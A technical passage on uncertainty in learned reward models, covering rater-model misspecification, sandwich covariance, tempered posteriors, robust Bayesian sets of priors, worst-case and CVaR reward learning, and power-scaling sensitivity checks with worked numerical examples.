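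An uncertainty penalty can't reliably correct this error. If we subtract k standard deviations from the long response's lead over the short response, the short response wins only if k exceeds 4.8. With 40,000 comparisons, k must exceed 48, because the standard deviation shrinks while the error stays the same. Held-out comparisons from the same raters don't reveal the problem, since the model correctly predicts that they choose the long response 62% of the time. Strictly, Bradley–Terry is correctly specified for these choices, because a reward that includes the length bonus reproduces them exactly, and the mistake is to treat that reward as what people value.

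### The sandwich covariance

Even as a statement about θ*, the posterior can have the wrong width. Let g be the gradient of the total log-likelihood at θ*, and H the curvature from the Laplace recipe, leaving out the prior's λI. The maximum-likelihood estimate misses θ* by roughly H⁻¹g. If J is the covariance of g over repeated datasets, then

covariance of the posterior ≈ H⁻¹,
covariance of the estimate ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹.

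The lower expression is the sandwich covariance, with J in the middle. The two expressions are equal when the model is right, because then J = H, but they generally differ when it is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior's width is still given by H⁻¹ when the model is wrong, so its intervals are centered correctly for θ* but can cover it far too rarely or far too often. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for models with several levels of unknowns.

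Counting labels more than once is a simple way to get the width wrong. Suppose 100 independent, nearly tied comparisons differ by one unit along a single feature. Each contributes a curvature of 0.25, so H = J = 25 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Now suppose the dataset contains each label four times and the model treats all 400 as independent:

1. The curvature H rises to 100, so the posterior's standard deviation falls to 0.1.
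2. The gradient g becomes four times as large, so J rises sixteenfold, to 400.
3. The sandwich variance is 400/100² = 0.04, so the estimate's real standard deviation is still 0.2.

A stated 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.1 on either side of its center. This is only 0.98 real standard deviations, so the interval covers θ* about 67% of the time. With sixteen copies of each label, coverage falls to 38%.

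Real datasets rarely contain exact copies, but weak correlation has a similar effect. If each rater labels 51 pairs and any two of a rater's labels have a correlation of 0.06, the variance of the total is 1 + 50 × 0.06 = 4 times what independence implies. A mild personal leaning could produce that much correlation, and so could a language model used as the rater with the same bias across thousands of pairs.

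Wrong probabilities alone seem to distort the width less. If the model assigns probability p to a choice that raters make with probability p₀, a comparison contributes p₀(1 − p)² + (1 − p₀)p² to J instead of p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, the contribution is 0.21 under the model, but it is actually 0.13 if p₀ is 0.9 and 0.29 if p₀ is 0.5. If every comparison were off by this much in the same direction, the stated standard deviation would be wrong by around 20%. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

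### Which biases are harmless

A length habit changes which response looks best. Some other departures from the rater model don't, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrated behavior instead of comparisons. Their framework has an assumed model f and a true process g, each of which maps a reward function to behavior. Given unlimited data from the true reward R, the learner settles on some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). They then choose a standard for when two rewards count as equivalent, such as having the same optimal policies. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if

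- f and g differ,
- the learner would reach an equivalent reward if f were correct,
- f can produce every behavior that g can produce, and
- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

They prove that f is robust to a different function g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that turns every reward into an equivalent one. A bias is therefore harmless when the person behaves as the model assumes, but for a different reward that is equivalent to the true one. The length habit can also be written as f(t(R)), but its t adds a length bonus, which changes the best response.

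For the standard models of behavior, this gives:

| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies | Errors that keep the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational (probability rises exponentially with an action's value) | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy (the demonstrator also values randomness) | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness |
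| Perfectly optimal | None | None; fails even when correct |

Bradley–Terry is the two-option version of the Boltzmann model, and an error in its noise level rescales the learned reward. The error is harmless in this framework because rescaling preserves the ranking of policies by expected reward. It can still cause overoptimization in RLHF, which trades reward against KL divergence. If the learned reward is twice as large as it should be, training with KL coefficient β gives the policy that β/2 would give with the correctly scaled reward.

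Skalse and Abate also prove that none of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The reason is that potential-shaping terms computed with the demonstrator's discount factor can't be inferred from demonstrations, yet the same terms can change the optimal policy under another discount factor. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

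The result requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same, but Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. The result can also fail to hold if the reward belongs to a restricted set. For instance, when only a single transition earns any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Suppose the true reward lies in some set with probability 1 − δ, the model is robust on that set, and the learner picks a reward from the set whenever one fits. The learner then reaches an equivalent reward with probability at least 1 − δ. A good prior could therefore make up for a wrong behavior model, though the paper doesn't analyze particular priors.

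### How fast the reward error grows

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures how wrong the human model is by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one. It measures the reward error by the squared distance between the true parameters θ_true and the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂.

One negative result covers problems with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0, there is a demonstrator whose policy stays within ε of the model in every state and for every reward, but whose data lead to a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The recorded actions are the demonstrator's most likely ones, so the error doesn't come from unlucky sampling.

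The example from Hong and colleagues puts the bias exactly where the data are. The demonstrator behaves as assumed except when θ is below 0.001, when actions in a tiny window around the recorded one become a billion times more likely. A narrow enough window still contains almost no probability, so the divergence stays small. But the dataset consists of an action from that window, and the learner explains it with an unrelated θ. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice, which seems right for human biases, since they don't depend on which actions end up in a dataset.

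Their positive result needs two conditions. The data must identify a single best θ, and the log-probability of every action, under both the true and the assumed policy, must curve downward in θ at a rate of at least c in every direction (strong log-concavity). Then

E‖θ̂ − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)].

With c = 1 and an average divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02, or a distance of about 0.14. The intuition for log-concavity is that raising the reward of chocolate shouldn't make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails.

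A Bradley–Terry head with more than one weight also fails the condition as stated, because a single comparison has no curvature perpendicular to its difference vector. A version that averages the curvature over the dataset might hold, but c would then be the curvature in the least-covered direction. If the comparisons never vary in some direction, c is zero and the bound does not limit the error.

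The bound can be very loose as well. For a short-sighted demonstrator, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a constant times the error in the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, that bound comes to 900, far too large to be informative. The case for optimism therefore rests more on their experiments:

- **Gridworlds.** In three small mazes, the unknown was the reward for reaching the goal. Simulated demonstrators either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction or discounted the future too heavily.
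- **Lunar Lander.** In this game of landing a spacecraft, the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Simulated demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning the game.
- **Human players.** Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards it.

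In all three experiments, the reward error shrank with the model error, without sudden jumps. But each experiment had only one unknown number, whereas a reward head has thousands. In the human test, the assumed model was improved by mixing in the right answer, so the result is weak evidence about a model that is wrong in some other way. None of the experiments measured posterior width.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a related bound for the Bradley–Terry model when the reward depends on hidden facts that the learner infers with an imperfect model. The bound on the reward error has a sampling term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate, a term for the imperfect model, and a term for the regularization that keeps the estimate stable. If the imperfect model stays fixed, more comparisons don't remove its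 term. A posterior that narrows towards zero width therefore reflects the sampling error but not the error from the imperfect model or the regularization.

### Treating biased people as merely noisy

Small model errors may do little harm, but human biases can be large. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control over chance events. Their main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and computed the posterior exactly, so there was no approximation error.

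They scored each posterior by its log loss, the average of −log(probability assigned to the true reward). When the learner treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning noisy but unbiased, the log loss could be worse than the prior's. For a uniform prior over 64 candidates, this means the true reward typically ended up with a probability below 1/64. In those cases, a penalty based on the prior's uncertainty would have done better than one based on the posterior's.

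For example, in a small gridworld, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one is beyond that horizon. A learner that assumes noisy but far-sighted planning treats this as a deliberate choice and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

A person's biases can help the learner infer their reward if it models those biases correctly. In a driving task with four candidate rewards, a learner that knew the driver's planning horizon had a log loss of 0.690 when the horizon was three steps and 1.383 when it was seven. Uniform guessing gives 1.386. The far-sighted drivers behaved almost identically whatever their reward, while the short-sighted ones drove off the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed. The learner needs a model of the bias to learn from this behavior, which is why a wrong model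 can mislead it so badly.

The model of the human doesn't have to be exact. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed noisy rationality. Modeling one form of short-sightedness as another also helped. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues, since in both papers a nearly correct model gives a usable reward. The papers differ mainly in how wrong the default model is. Neither paper tested pairs of language model responses, so how far Bradley–Terry is from real raters still has to be measured.

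### Assuming the wrong options

A choice is evidence about preferences only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging.

The experiments measured the effect in four 20 × 20 gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, while the learner assumed the person was choosing from a different set. Each kind of mismatch had 24 cases. The experiments compared the resulting posterior with the one the correct set would have given, using entropy (a measure of spread) and regret (the loss in true reward from planning with the wrong posterior).

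| Options the learner assumes | Could the person choose the best one? | Learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Too high (entropy 0.256 too low) | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Too low (entropy 0.256 too high) | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | Either | 2.059 |

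Negative regret means the wrong set happened to help. When the best option is available to the person, the "too few" and "too many" results mirror each other, because swapping the two sets turns one kind of case into the other without changing the person's choice.

The mean regret of 2.059 comes from a few very bad cases. The median was zero, as in every row, but the worst case was 24.7. The standard deviation was 6.4 over 24 cases, so the mean is imprecise. The very bad cases occur when the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad, but the learner assumes that better routes were available and the worse ones were not. The person's choice then looks like the worst available, so the learner infers that the person wants long routes through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

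A learner's confidence doesn't reliably indicate its accuracy. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed the person had considered others too. The learner's posterior was badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666, but it was also too wide, with entropy 0.614 above the correct value. A penalty would have had some chance of helping there, but it would have less chance where the learner is both wrong and overconfident.

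Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the dataset records both options. The closest equivalent occurs when a rater skims a long answer or can't check its code, and so judges something other than the two recorded responses. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the mildest mismatch more likely and the worst one less likely.

### Tempering

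The standard repair for an overconfident posterior is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

p_α(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ)^α · p(θ).

At α = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at α = 0 it is the prior. In the linear head, tempering multiplies the data's curvature by α and leaves λ unchanged. Setting α = 0.25 therefore makes 400 comparisons count as 100, which is exactly the right correction if every label appears four times. Small changes to α also serve as a diagnostic, which the next section covers.

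Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that the ordinary posterior can fail by more than its width. They fitted linear regression, which assumes equally noisy observations, to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved its weight to models with more and more features. Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses α as follows:

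1. For a candidate α, go through the observations in order.
2. Before each one, form the tempered posterior from the earlier observations.
3. Compute the log loss of each θ on the new observation, and average it over that posterior.
4. Add up these averages, and keep the α with the smallest total.

Scoring each θ separately penalizes a posterior spread over many parameters that each predict badly, even if their blend predicts well. In these experiments, SafeBayes chose small values of α and gave much better results.

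Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, attributes part of the failure to the prior. In a version of the example with 100 observations and 40 features, Bochkina calculates that the prior halves every coefficient. This looks overstated, because the calculation treats the expected value of XᵀX, where X is the table of features, as the identity matrix. For 100 rows of standard normal features, it is 100 times the identity matrix, so the prior shrinks each coefficient by about 1%.

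The best choice of α depends on what the posterior is used for. *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (Thomas and Corander, 2019) picks the α that best predicts held-out data, then trains a classifier to distinguish simulated data from real data to check for remaining misfit. In one example, the model assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1 when the truth is about 3. With 1,000 observations, the best α for prediction is about one in a million. The posterior for the mean then has a standard deviation of about 3, which makes up for the noise missing from the model's predictions. But the sample mean's real standard deviation is only 0.095, and matching that would take an α of about 0.001. An uncertainty penalty should be based on uncertainty about the reward, so an α chosen for prediction could make the penalty far too cautious.

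Bochkina reviews rules that aim at the sandwich covariance instead. One sets α so that the largest precision (inverse variance) in any direction matches the sandwich's largest. Another matches the sum of the precisions. Both give 0.25 when every label appears four times, but a single α can't fix directions that need different corrections. Suppose the head has two directions with a stated curvature of 100 each, and only the labels for direction 1 appear four times. Leaving out the prior:

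| Choice of α | Standard deviation, direction 1 (should be 0.20) | Standard deviation, direction 2 (should be 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (matching the largest precision) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.625 (matching the sum) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 (correct for direction 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Matching the largest precision changes nothing, because direction 2 already has the correct precision. Using the full sandwich covariance would correct both directions, but it requires estimating J, and to do that we need to know which labels depend on each other.

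Neither tempering nor the sandwich removes bias. Multiplying the log-likelihood by α leaves its peak where it was, at θ* in the limit, and only lets the prior pull harder. In the length example, with 400 comparisons and λ = 1:

| α | Long response's lead | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.1 |

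The 95% interval includes the true gap of −0.5 only when α is below about 0.04, which makes 400 comparisons count as fewer than 16. Tempering that strongly also discards most of the correct information in the labels about other features. At α = 0.01, a penalty with k = 1 puts the short response first, but only because it is the reference. If the long response were the reference, the same penalty would increase the long response's lead.

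*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) adjusts α during data collection. The task is to find the maximum of an unknown function by choosing one point at a time. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², tempering is equivalent to assuming a variance of σ²/α. The procedure lowers α when prediction errors exceed the stated uncertainty and moves it back towards 1 as calibration improves. In a one-dimensional illustration, a search with α = 0.1 had found a value of 0.97 by the tenth step, while searches with α = 0.5 and α = 1 had reached about 0.82. The theory also includes a penalty for tempering too much. In the length example, a procedure like this would keep α near 1 and leave the reward wrong, because the raters keep choosing the long response as often as the model predicts.

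## Sensitivity analysis: sets of priors and power-scaling

In the two-direction example, the curvature matrix has only two entries, so it's easy to see which uncertainty comes from the prior. A real reward head has thousands of directions, and nobody knows in advance which ones the comparisons give no information about. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) distinguishes two ways to find out how much a posterior depends on its inputs. A global analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors and computes the range of answers. A local analysis changes an input slightly and measures how far the posterior moves.

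### Replacing one prior with a set

Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. One of its standard tools is the ε-contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986) studied in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq.

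Here π₀ is the base prior, ε is how much error the analyst thinks it may contain, and q is any distribution from a chosen family. If ε = 0.05 and q can be any distribution, the analyst gives the base prior 95% of the weight and makes no assumption about the other 5%.

To derive the lowest posterior expected reward in this class, let L(θ) be the likelihood, r(θ) the reward of some response, m₀ the average of L under π₀, and μ₀ the posterior mean reward under π₀.

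1. The posterior is again a mixture. Its two components have weights proportional to (1 − ε)m₀ and εm_q, where m_q is the average of L under q.
2. The posterior expected reward is therefore [(1 − ε)m₀μ₀ + ε · average of L·r under q] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εm_q].
3. This ratio is lowest when q puts all its probability on a single θ, so the lower bound is the minimum over θ of [(1 − ε)m₀μ₀ + εL(θ)r(θ)] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL(θ)].
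4. If the data don't inform θ, then L(θ) = m₀ everywhere. The likelihood cancels, leaving (1 − ε)μ₀ + ε · (lowest possible reward).

With a base mean of 2, a floor of −10 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4. With a floor of −100 it is −3.1, and without a floor it is minus infinity for any ε above zero. Reward models normally output unbounded numbers, so somebody has to choose a floor, and the bound depends on that choice.

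In the informed direction of the linear head, by contrast, with a curvature of 100 and λ = 1, a 5% contamination can lower the mean reward of the response (1, 0) by only about 0.025, a quarter of the reward's standard deviation. No floor is necessary, because the likelihood almost rules out extreme weights.

*Mixture priors for replication studies* (Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for updating the weights in a prior that mixes an original experiment's result with a vague alternative. In its psychology example, the original experiment found an effect of 0.21. If both components start at 50%, the formula raises the weight on the original result to 90% after a replication that found 0.29, and lowers it to 8% after one that found −0.18. The weights change because the components predict different data. If two priors differ only in a direction the data don't inform,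 they predict the same data, so a 5% weight on one of them stays at 5%.

But the bound of 1.4 assumes that the contamination does not change the prior on the informed weight. If q can be any distribution, it can also put the informed weight exactly at its best-fitting value. It then assigns the 400 comparisons about ten times the probability that the base prior does, because the base prior spreads its probability over many values. The posterior probability of the contamination rises from 5% to 35%, and the lower bound falls from 1.4 to −2.2. With 40,000 comparisons, that probability rises to 84% and the bound falls to −8.1. More data about one direction makes the bound worse in the other because of a defect in the class of priors, not because of the reward.

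Berger and Berliner also consider contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak. If q must be symmetric around the base mean of 2, it cannot change the mean in an uninformed direction, but with the same floor of −10 it can still raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.8. Without any restriction on shape, putting all of q at −10 lowers the mean by only 0.6 but raises the standard deviation to 2.8, so the mean minus one standard deviation drops from 1 to −1.4. An uncertainty penalty is therefore much more sensitive than the mean reward to a small doubt about the prior.

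### Varying only what the data can't revise

*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) avoids the defect by splitting the prior as Gustafson does. It keeps one prior for φ, the part that determines the distribution of the data, because the data can revise that prior. For the rest, it allows every conditional prior consistent with φ and the stated restrictions. The values that remain possible for a given φ form the identified set.

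Two of their results make this practical for a single number such as a response's reward:

- The posterior means under all these priors fill an interval. Its lower end is the average, over the posterior of φ, of the lowest value in the identified set, and its upper end is the average of the highest value.
- The smallest posterior probability of a claim, over all the priors, is the probability that the whole identified set satisfies the claim.

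They also define a robust credible region, which has at least the stated probability under every prior in the set. Comparing its width with that of an ordinary credible interval gives a measure of how much the choice of one prior contributed:

1 − (width of the ordinary interval) / (width of the robust one).

To apply this to the linear head with λ = 1, suppose that the weight on the uninformed direction can't exceed 3 in size. The Gaussian prior puts only 0.3% of its probability beyond that limit. The 95% intervals around the mean reward are then:

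| Features of the response | Ordinary interval | Robust interval | Contribution of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ±0.20 | ±0.20 | 0% |
| (1, 0.1) | ±0.28 | ±0.50 | 44% |
| (1, 1) | ±1.97 | ±3.20 | 38% |

The choice of prior on the uninformed direction does not affect the familiar response at (1, 0). For the other responses, about two fifths of the apparent precision comes from the prior's bell shape inside the limit. The measure still depends on the limit. If the weight could be as large as 30, the prior's contribution at (1, 1) would be 93%.

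In economics, this kind of check has overturned some apparent findings. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied it to a standard model of how output responds to a change in monetary policy. Every 90% robust region included zero. When the model restricted only the signs of certain responses, the prior largely determined the ordinary Bayesian results. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have exposed the same problem in other applications of these models.

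The approach also gives a decision rule, which is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the fact that the worst expected loss over all the priors equals the posterior average of the worst loss within the identified set. One can therefore draw φ from its posterior, find the worst loss for each draw, and average the results. The rule doesn't depend on any prior that the data can't revise, but it does depend on the limits of the identified set.

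### Worst-case reward learning

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, drop the prior altogether. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and those that survive all of it form the feasible set. Most existing methods pick one member of this set more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output x that minimizes

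the maximum, over rewards r in the feasible set, of loss(r, x).

The minimized value is called the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for a given task. The same feedback can be informative for one task and not for another.

Their illustration has a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of item on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The learner sees six pieces of feedback, made up of demonstrations and comparisons. The steps are:

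1. Find the feasible reward that favors steering left the most. It gives a preference of −0.62.
2. Find the one that favors steering right the most. It gives 1.02.
3. Report the midpoint, 0.2, with half the range, 0.82, as the worst-case error.

The true preference is 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. Picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an error of up to 1.01. If the chosen reward and the true one had been at opposite ends of the range, the error would have been 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers.

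When the task is to output a whole reward function, the robust answer is the center of the feasible set, meaning the point whose distance to the farthest member is smallest. This point can lie outside the set, in which case the recommended reward is inconsistent with some of the feedback.

Without a prior, other assumptions matter more. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to between 0 and 1, which keeps the range finite, just as the floor of −10 does. Their algorithm also treats comparisons as error-free, so one mistaken label can exclude the true reward. When annotators agree only 60 to 75% of the time, a large preference dataset would almost certainly contain contradictions and might leave no feasible reward.

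Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, loosen the constraints. They set a limit on how far each demonstrator's behavior falls short of the best possible, and keep the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. They prove that this set can only shrink as demonstrators are added, and test the method in gridworlds and in fine-tuning language models. The limits replace the rater model used elsewhere. If a limit is too low, the set may exclude the true reward. However strict the limits are, the set also includes useless rewards, such as a constant that makes every behavior equally good, so Kim and colleagues need an extra selection rule to avoid them.

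### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning for the worst case makes agents too cautious. A robot might refuse to cross red flooring because it could conceivably be lava, and a car might never merge onto a busy highway. Planning for the average reward ignores the tail entirely. Their method, BROIL, maximizes a blend:

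v · (expected return) + (1 − v) · (average return over the worst few percent of reward functions).

The second quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the user picks v between 0 and 1. Given a sample of reward functions, a computer can find the best policy quickly by solving a linear program.

One of their test problems is a factory whose machines become riskier to leave unrepaired as they age. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior in which neglect is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With v = 1, the policy never repairs anything. With v = 0, where only the worst 1% counts, it always repairs the oldest machines and sometimes repairs younger ones. Intermediate values of v slightly lowered expected return and greatly improved the tail.

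In another problem, a demonstrator crossed white squares on a grid and never entered the red ones, so the penalty for red remained uncertain. The policy optimized for the average reward took a shortcut through red. A tail-focused policy avoided red entirely when Brown and colleagues measured its return relative to the demonstrator's. When they measured its return without that baseline, it cut through one red square, because white squares might carry penalties too. Which policy counts as cautious therefore depends on the baseline as well as on v.

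BROIL takes a distribution over reward functions as given. For a Gaussian posterior, the average over the worst 5% is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, so BROIL with a 5% tail reduces to an uncertainty penalty with k = 2.06(1 − v). In the two-direction example, a response at (1, 1) with a mean of zero has a tail average of −2.1 when λ = 1 and −20.6 when λ = 0.01.

A small doubt about the prior also has its largest effect in the tail. The uninformed response, with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a floor of −10, averages −0.06 over its worst 5%. If a 5% contamination sits at the floor, it makes up that entire tail and lowers the tail average to −10, while the mean drops only to 1.4.

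### Whether wide sets paralyze choice

Critics of sets of priors usually object that the resulting range is too wide to act on. Bonhomme (2019), in *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"*, points out that people add prior information because the data alone may not be informative enough. Taking the worst case over a large class of priors can discard that information. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) similarly criticize allowing every conditional prior, because the set then includes priors that give an extreme scenario a probability of one.

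*Estimation under Ambiguity* (2019) allows only priors within a certain KL divergence of a benchmark. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) generalizes the set of conditional priors in another way, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between a single prior and all of them.

A short calculation shows what the KL version means for rewards. Suppose that the benchmark for an uninformed reward is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. Shifting it down by δ without changing its width costs a divergence of δ²/(2s²), and no other change lowers the mean as cheaply. Among all priors within a divergence of ρ, the lowest mean is therefore

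μ − s√(2ρ).

This is an uncertainty penalty with k = √(2ρ). For example, a penalty of one standard deviation corresponds to the worst case over all priors within a divergence of 0.5. The result gives uncertainty penalties a reasonable justification, and the range is finite without a floor. But s is the benchmark's standard deviation, which is 1/√λ in the linear head, so with k = 1 the worst case is 1 below the mean when λ = 1 and 10 below it when λ = 0.01. Narrowing the set of priors makes it possible to choose again, but it does so by bringing back the dependence on λ.

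Some of the indecision also comes from evaluating one response at a time. Suppose two responses have features (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the first weight, which the data inform, is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the prior on the second weight is unrestricted, each reward has a huge range. But the difference between the rewards doesn't involve that weight, so every conditional prior gives the first response a lead of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A set of priors only blocks a decision when the options differ in a feature whose weight the data don't inform. In those cases a single prior would still produce an answer, but that answer would come from the prior.

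### Power-scaling

Computing the range over a set of priors can be difficult in a model with thousands of weights. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a local check that needs little computation. It raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α near 1, which strengthens that component when α is above 1 and weakens it when α is below 1. Power-scaling a Gaussian prior leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the standard deviation by 1/√α. Power-scaling the likelihood is the same operation as tempering, but it is used here to diagnose problems rather than correct them.

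The method doesn't refit the model. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model once and take draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior.
2. To power-scale the prior, give draw s the importance weight p(θ_s)^(α − 1). To power-scale the likelihood, use p(data | θ_s)^(α − 1) instead.
3. Use the weighted draws to estimate what the posterior would have been. A smoothing step stabilizes the largest weights and warns when they make the estimate unreliable.
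4. Measure the distance between the original and the weighted posterior for each quantity of interest.

The distance compares cumulative distribution functions, P for the original and Q for the weighted draws. It starts from the cumulative Jensen–Shannon divergence,

CJS(P‖Q) = ∫ P log₂(2P/(P + Q)) dθ + (1/(2 ln 2)) ∫ (Q − P) dθ.

Kallioinen and colleagues add CJS(P‖Q) and CJS(Q‖P), divide by ∫(P + Q) dθ and take the square root. The result is a distance between 0 and 1. They define sensitivity as the rate at which this distance grows per doubling of α, and estimate it by changing α by 1% in each direction. They treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, 0.05 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations in the mean, or a change of about 30% in the standard deviation, when α doubles. This threshold is a convention, and they suggest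 adapting it to the problem.

The combination of the two sensitivities suggests a diagnosis:

| Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate and the prior hardly matters |
| High | High | The prior and the data conflict |
| High | Low | The data are weak relative to the prior |
| Low | Low | Neither is informative; Kallioinen and colleagues expect fitting problems to reveal this |

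They tested the third case with 1,000 simulated datasets of 25 yes-or-no observations each. The fitted logistic regression had the correct form every time, but in such small samples the labels are sometimes completely or nearly separable. For each dataset, they counted how many observations would have to be removed to make the labels completely separable. Prior sensitivity was high when the count was at or near zero and low when it was large. The check therefore detects a problem with a particular dataset even when nothing is wrong with the model.

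The same pattern appeared in real measurements of 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit. The six measurements separate genuine notes from counterfeit ones perfectly. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, with sensitivities from 0.07 to 0.25, and most had low sensitivity to the likelihood. No choice of prior would remove the warning, because these data can't determine the size of the coefficients.

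The body-fat example in Kallioinen et al. shows a conflict between prior and data. The model predicts body fat from thirteen measurements and gives every coefficient the same prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient had a prior sensitivity above 0.03. The conflict arose because wrist circumference has a variance of only 0.83, compared with 102.65 for abdomen circumference. It therefore needs a much larger coefficient to have a comparable effect, and the shared prior pulled that coefficient toward zero. After Kallioinen and colleagues matched each prior to the spread of its measurement, the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to zero.

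Giving thousands of features one shared λ in a Bayesian linear reward head is the same choice. If some features vary much less than others across the training pairs, the prior will restrain their weights in the same way, and the trained rewards may look just as reasonable.

Models with separate parameters for each person can be especially sensitive. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (Potter, Everett et al., 2025) applied power-scaling to models of 70 young psychiatric inpatients. A model that fitted each patient separately was highly sensitive for patients with little data, but one that also learned how similar the patients were to each other was robust. Reward models that give every rater a separate reliability probably have the same problem with raters who label only a few pairs.

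### Power-scaling a reward head

The figures below show what the check would find for the two-direction head with λ = 1. They are derived from the Laplace formula, not measured in an experiment. Doubling the prior's power raises λ from 1 to 2, and doubling the likelihood's power raises the data's curvature from 100 to 200.

| Features of the response | Standard deviation | Prior's power doubled | Likelihood's power doubled | Prior's share |
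|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.0995 | 0.0990 | 0.0705 | 1% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.141 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 51% |
| (1, 1) | 1.005 | 0.714 | 1.002 | 99% |

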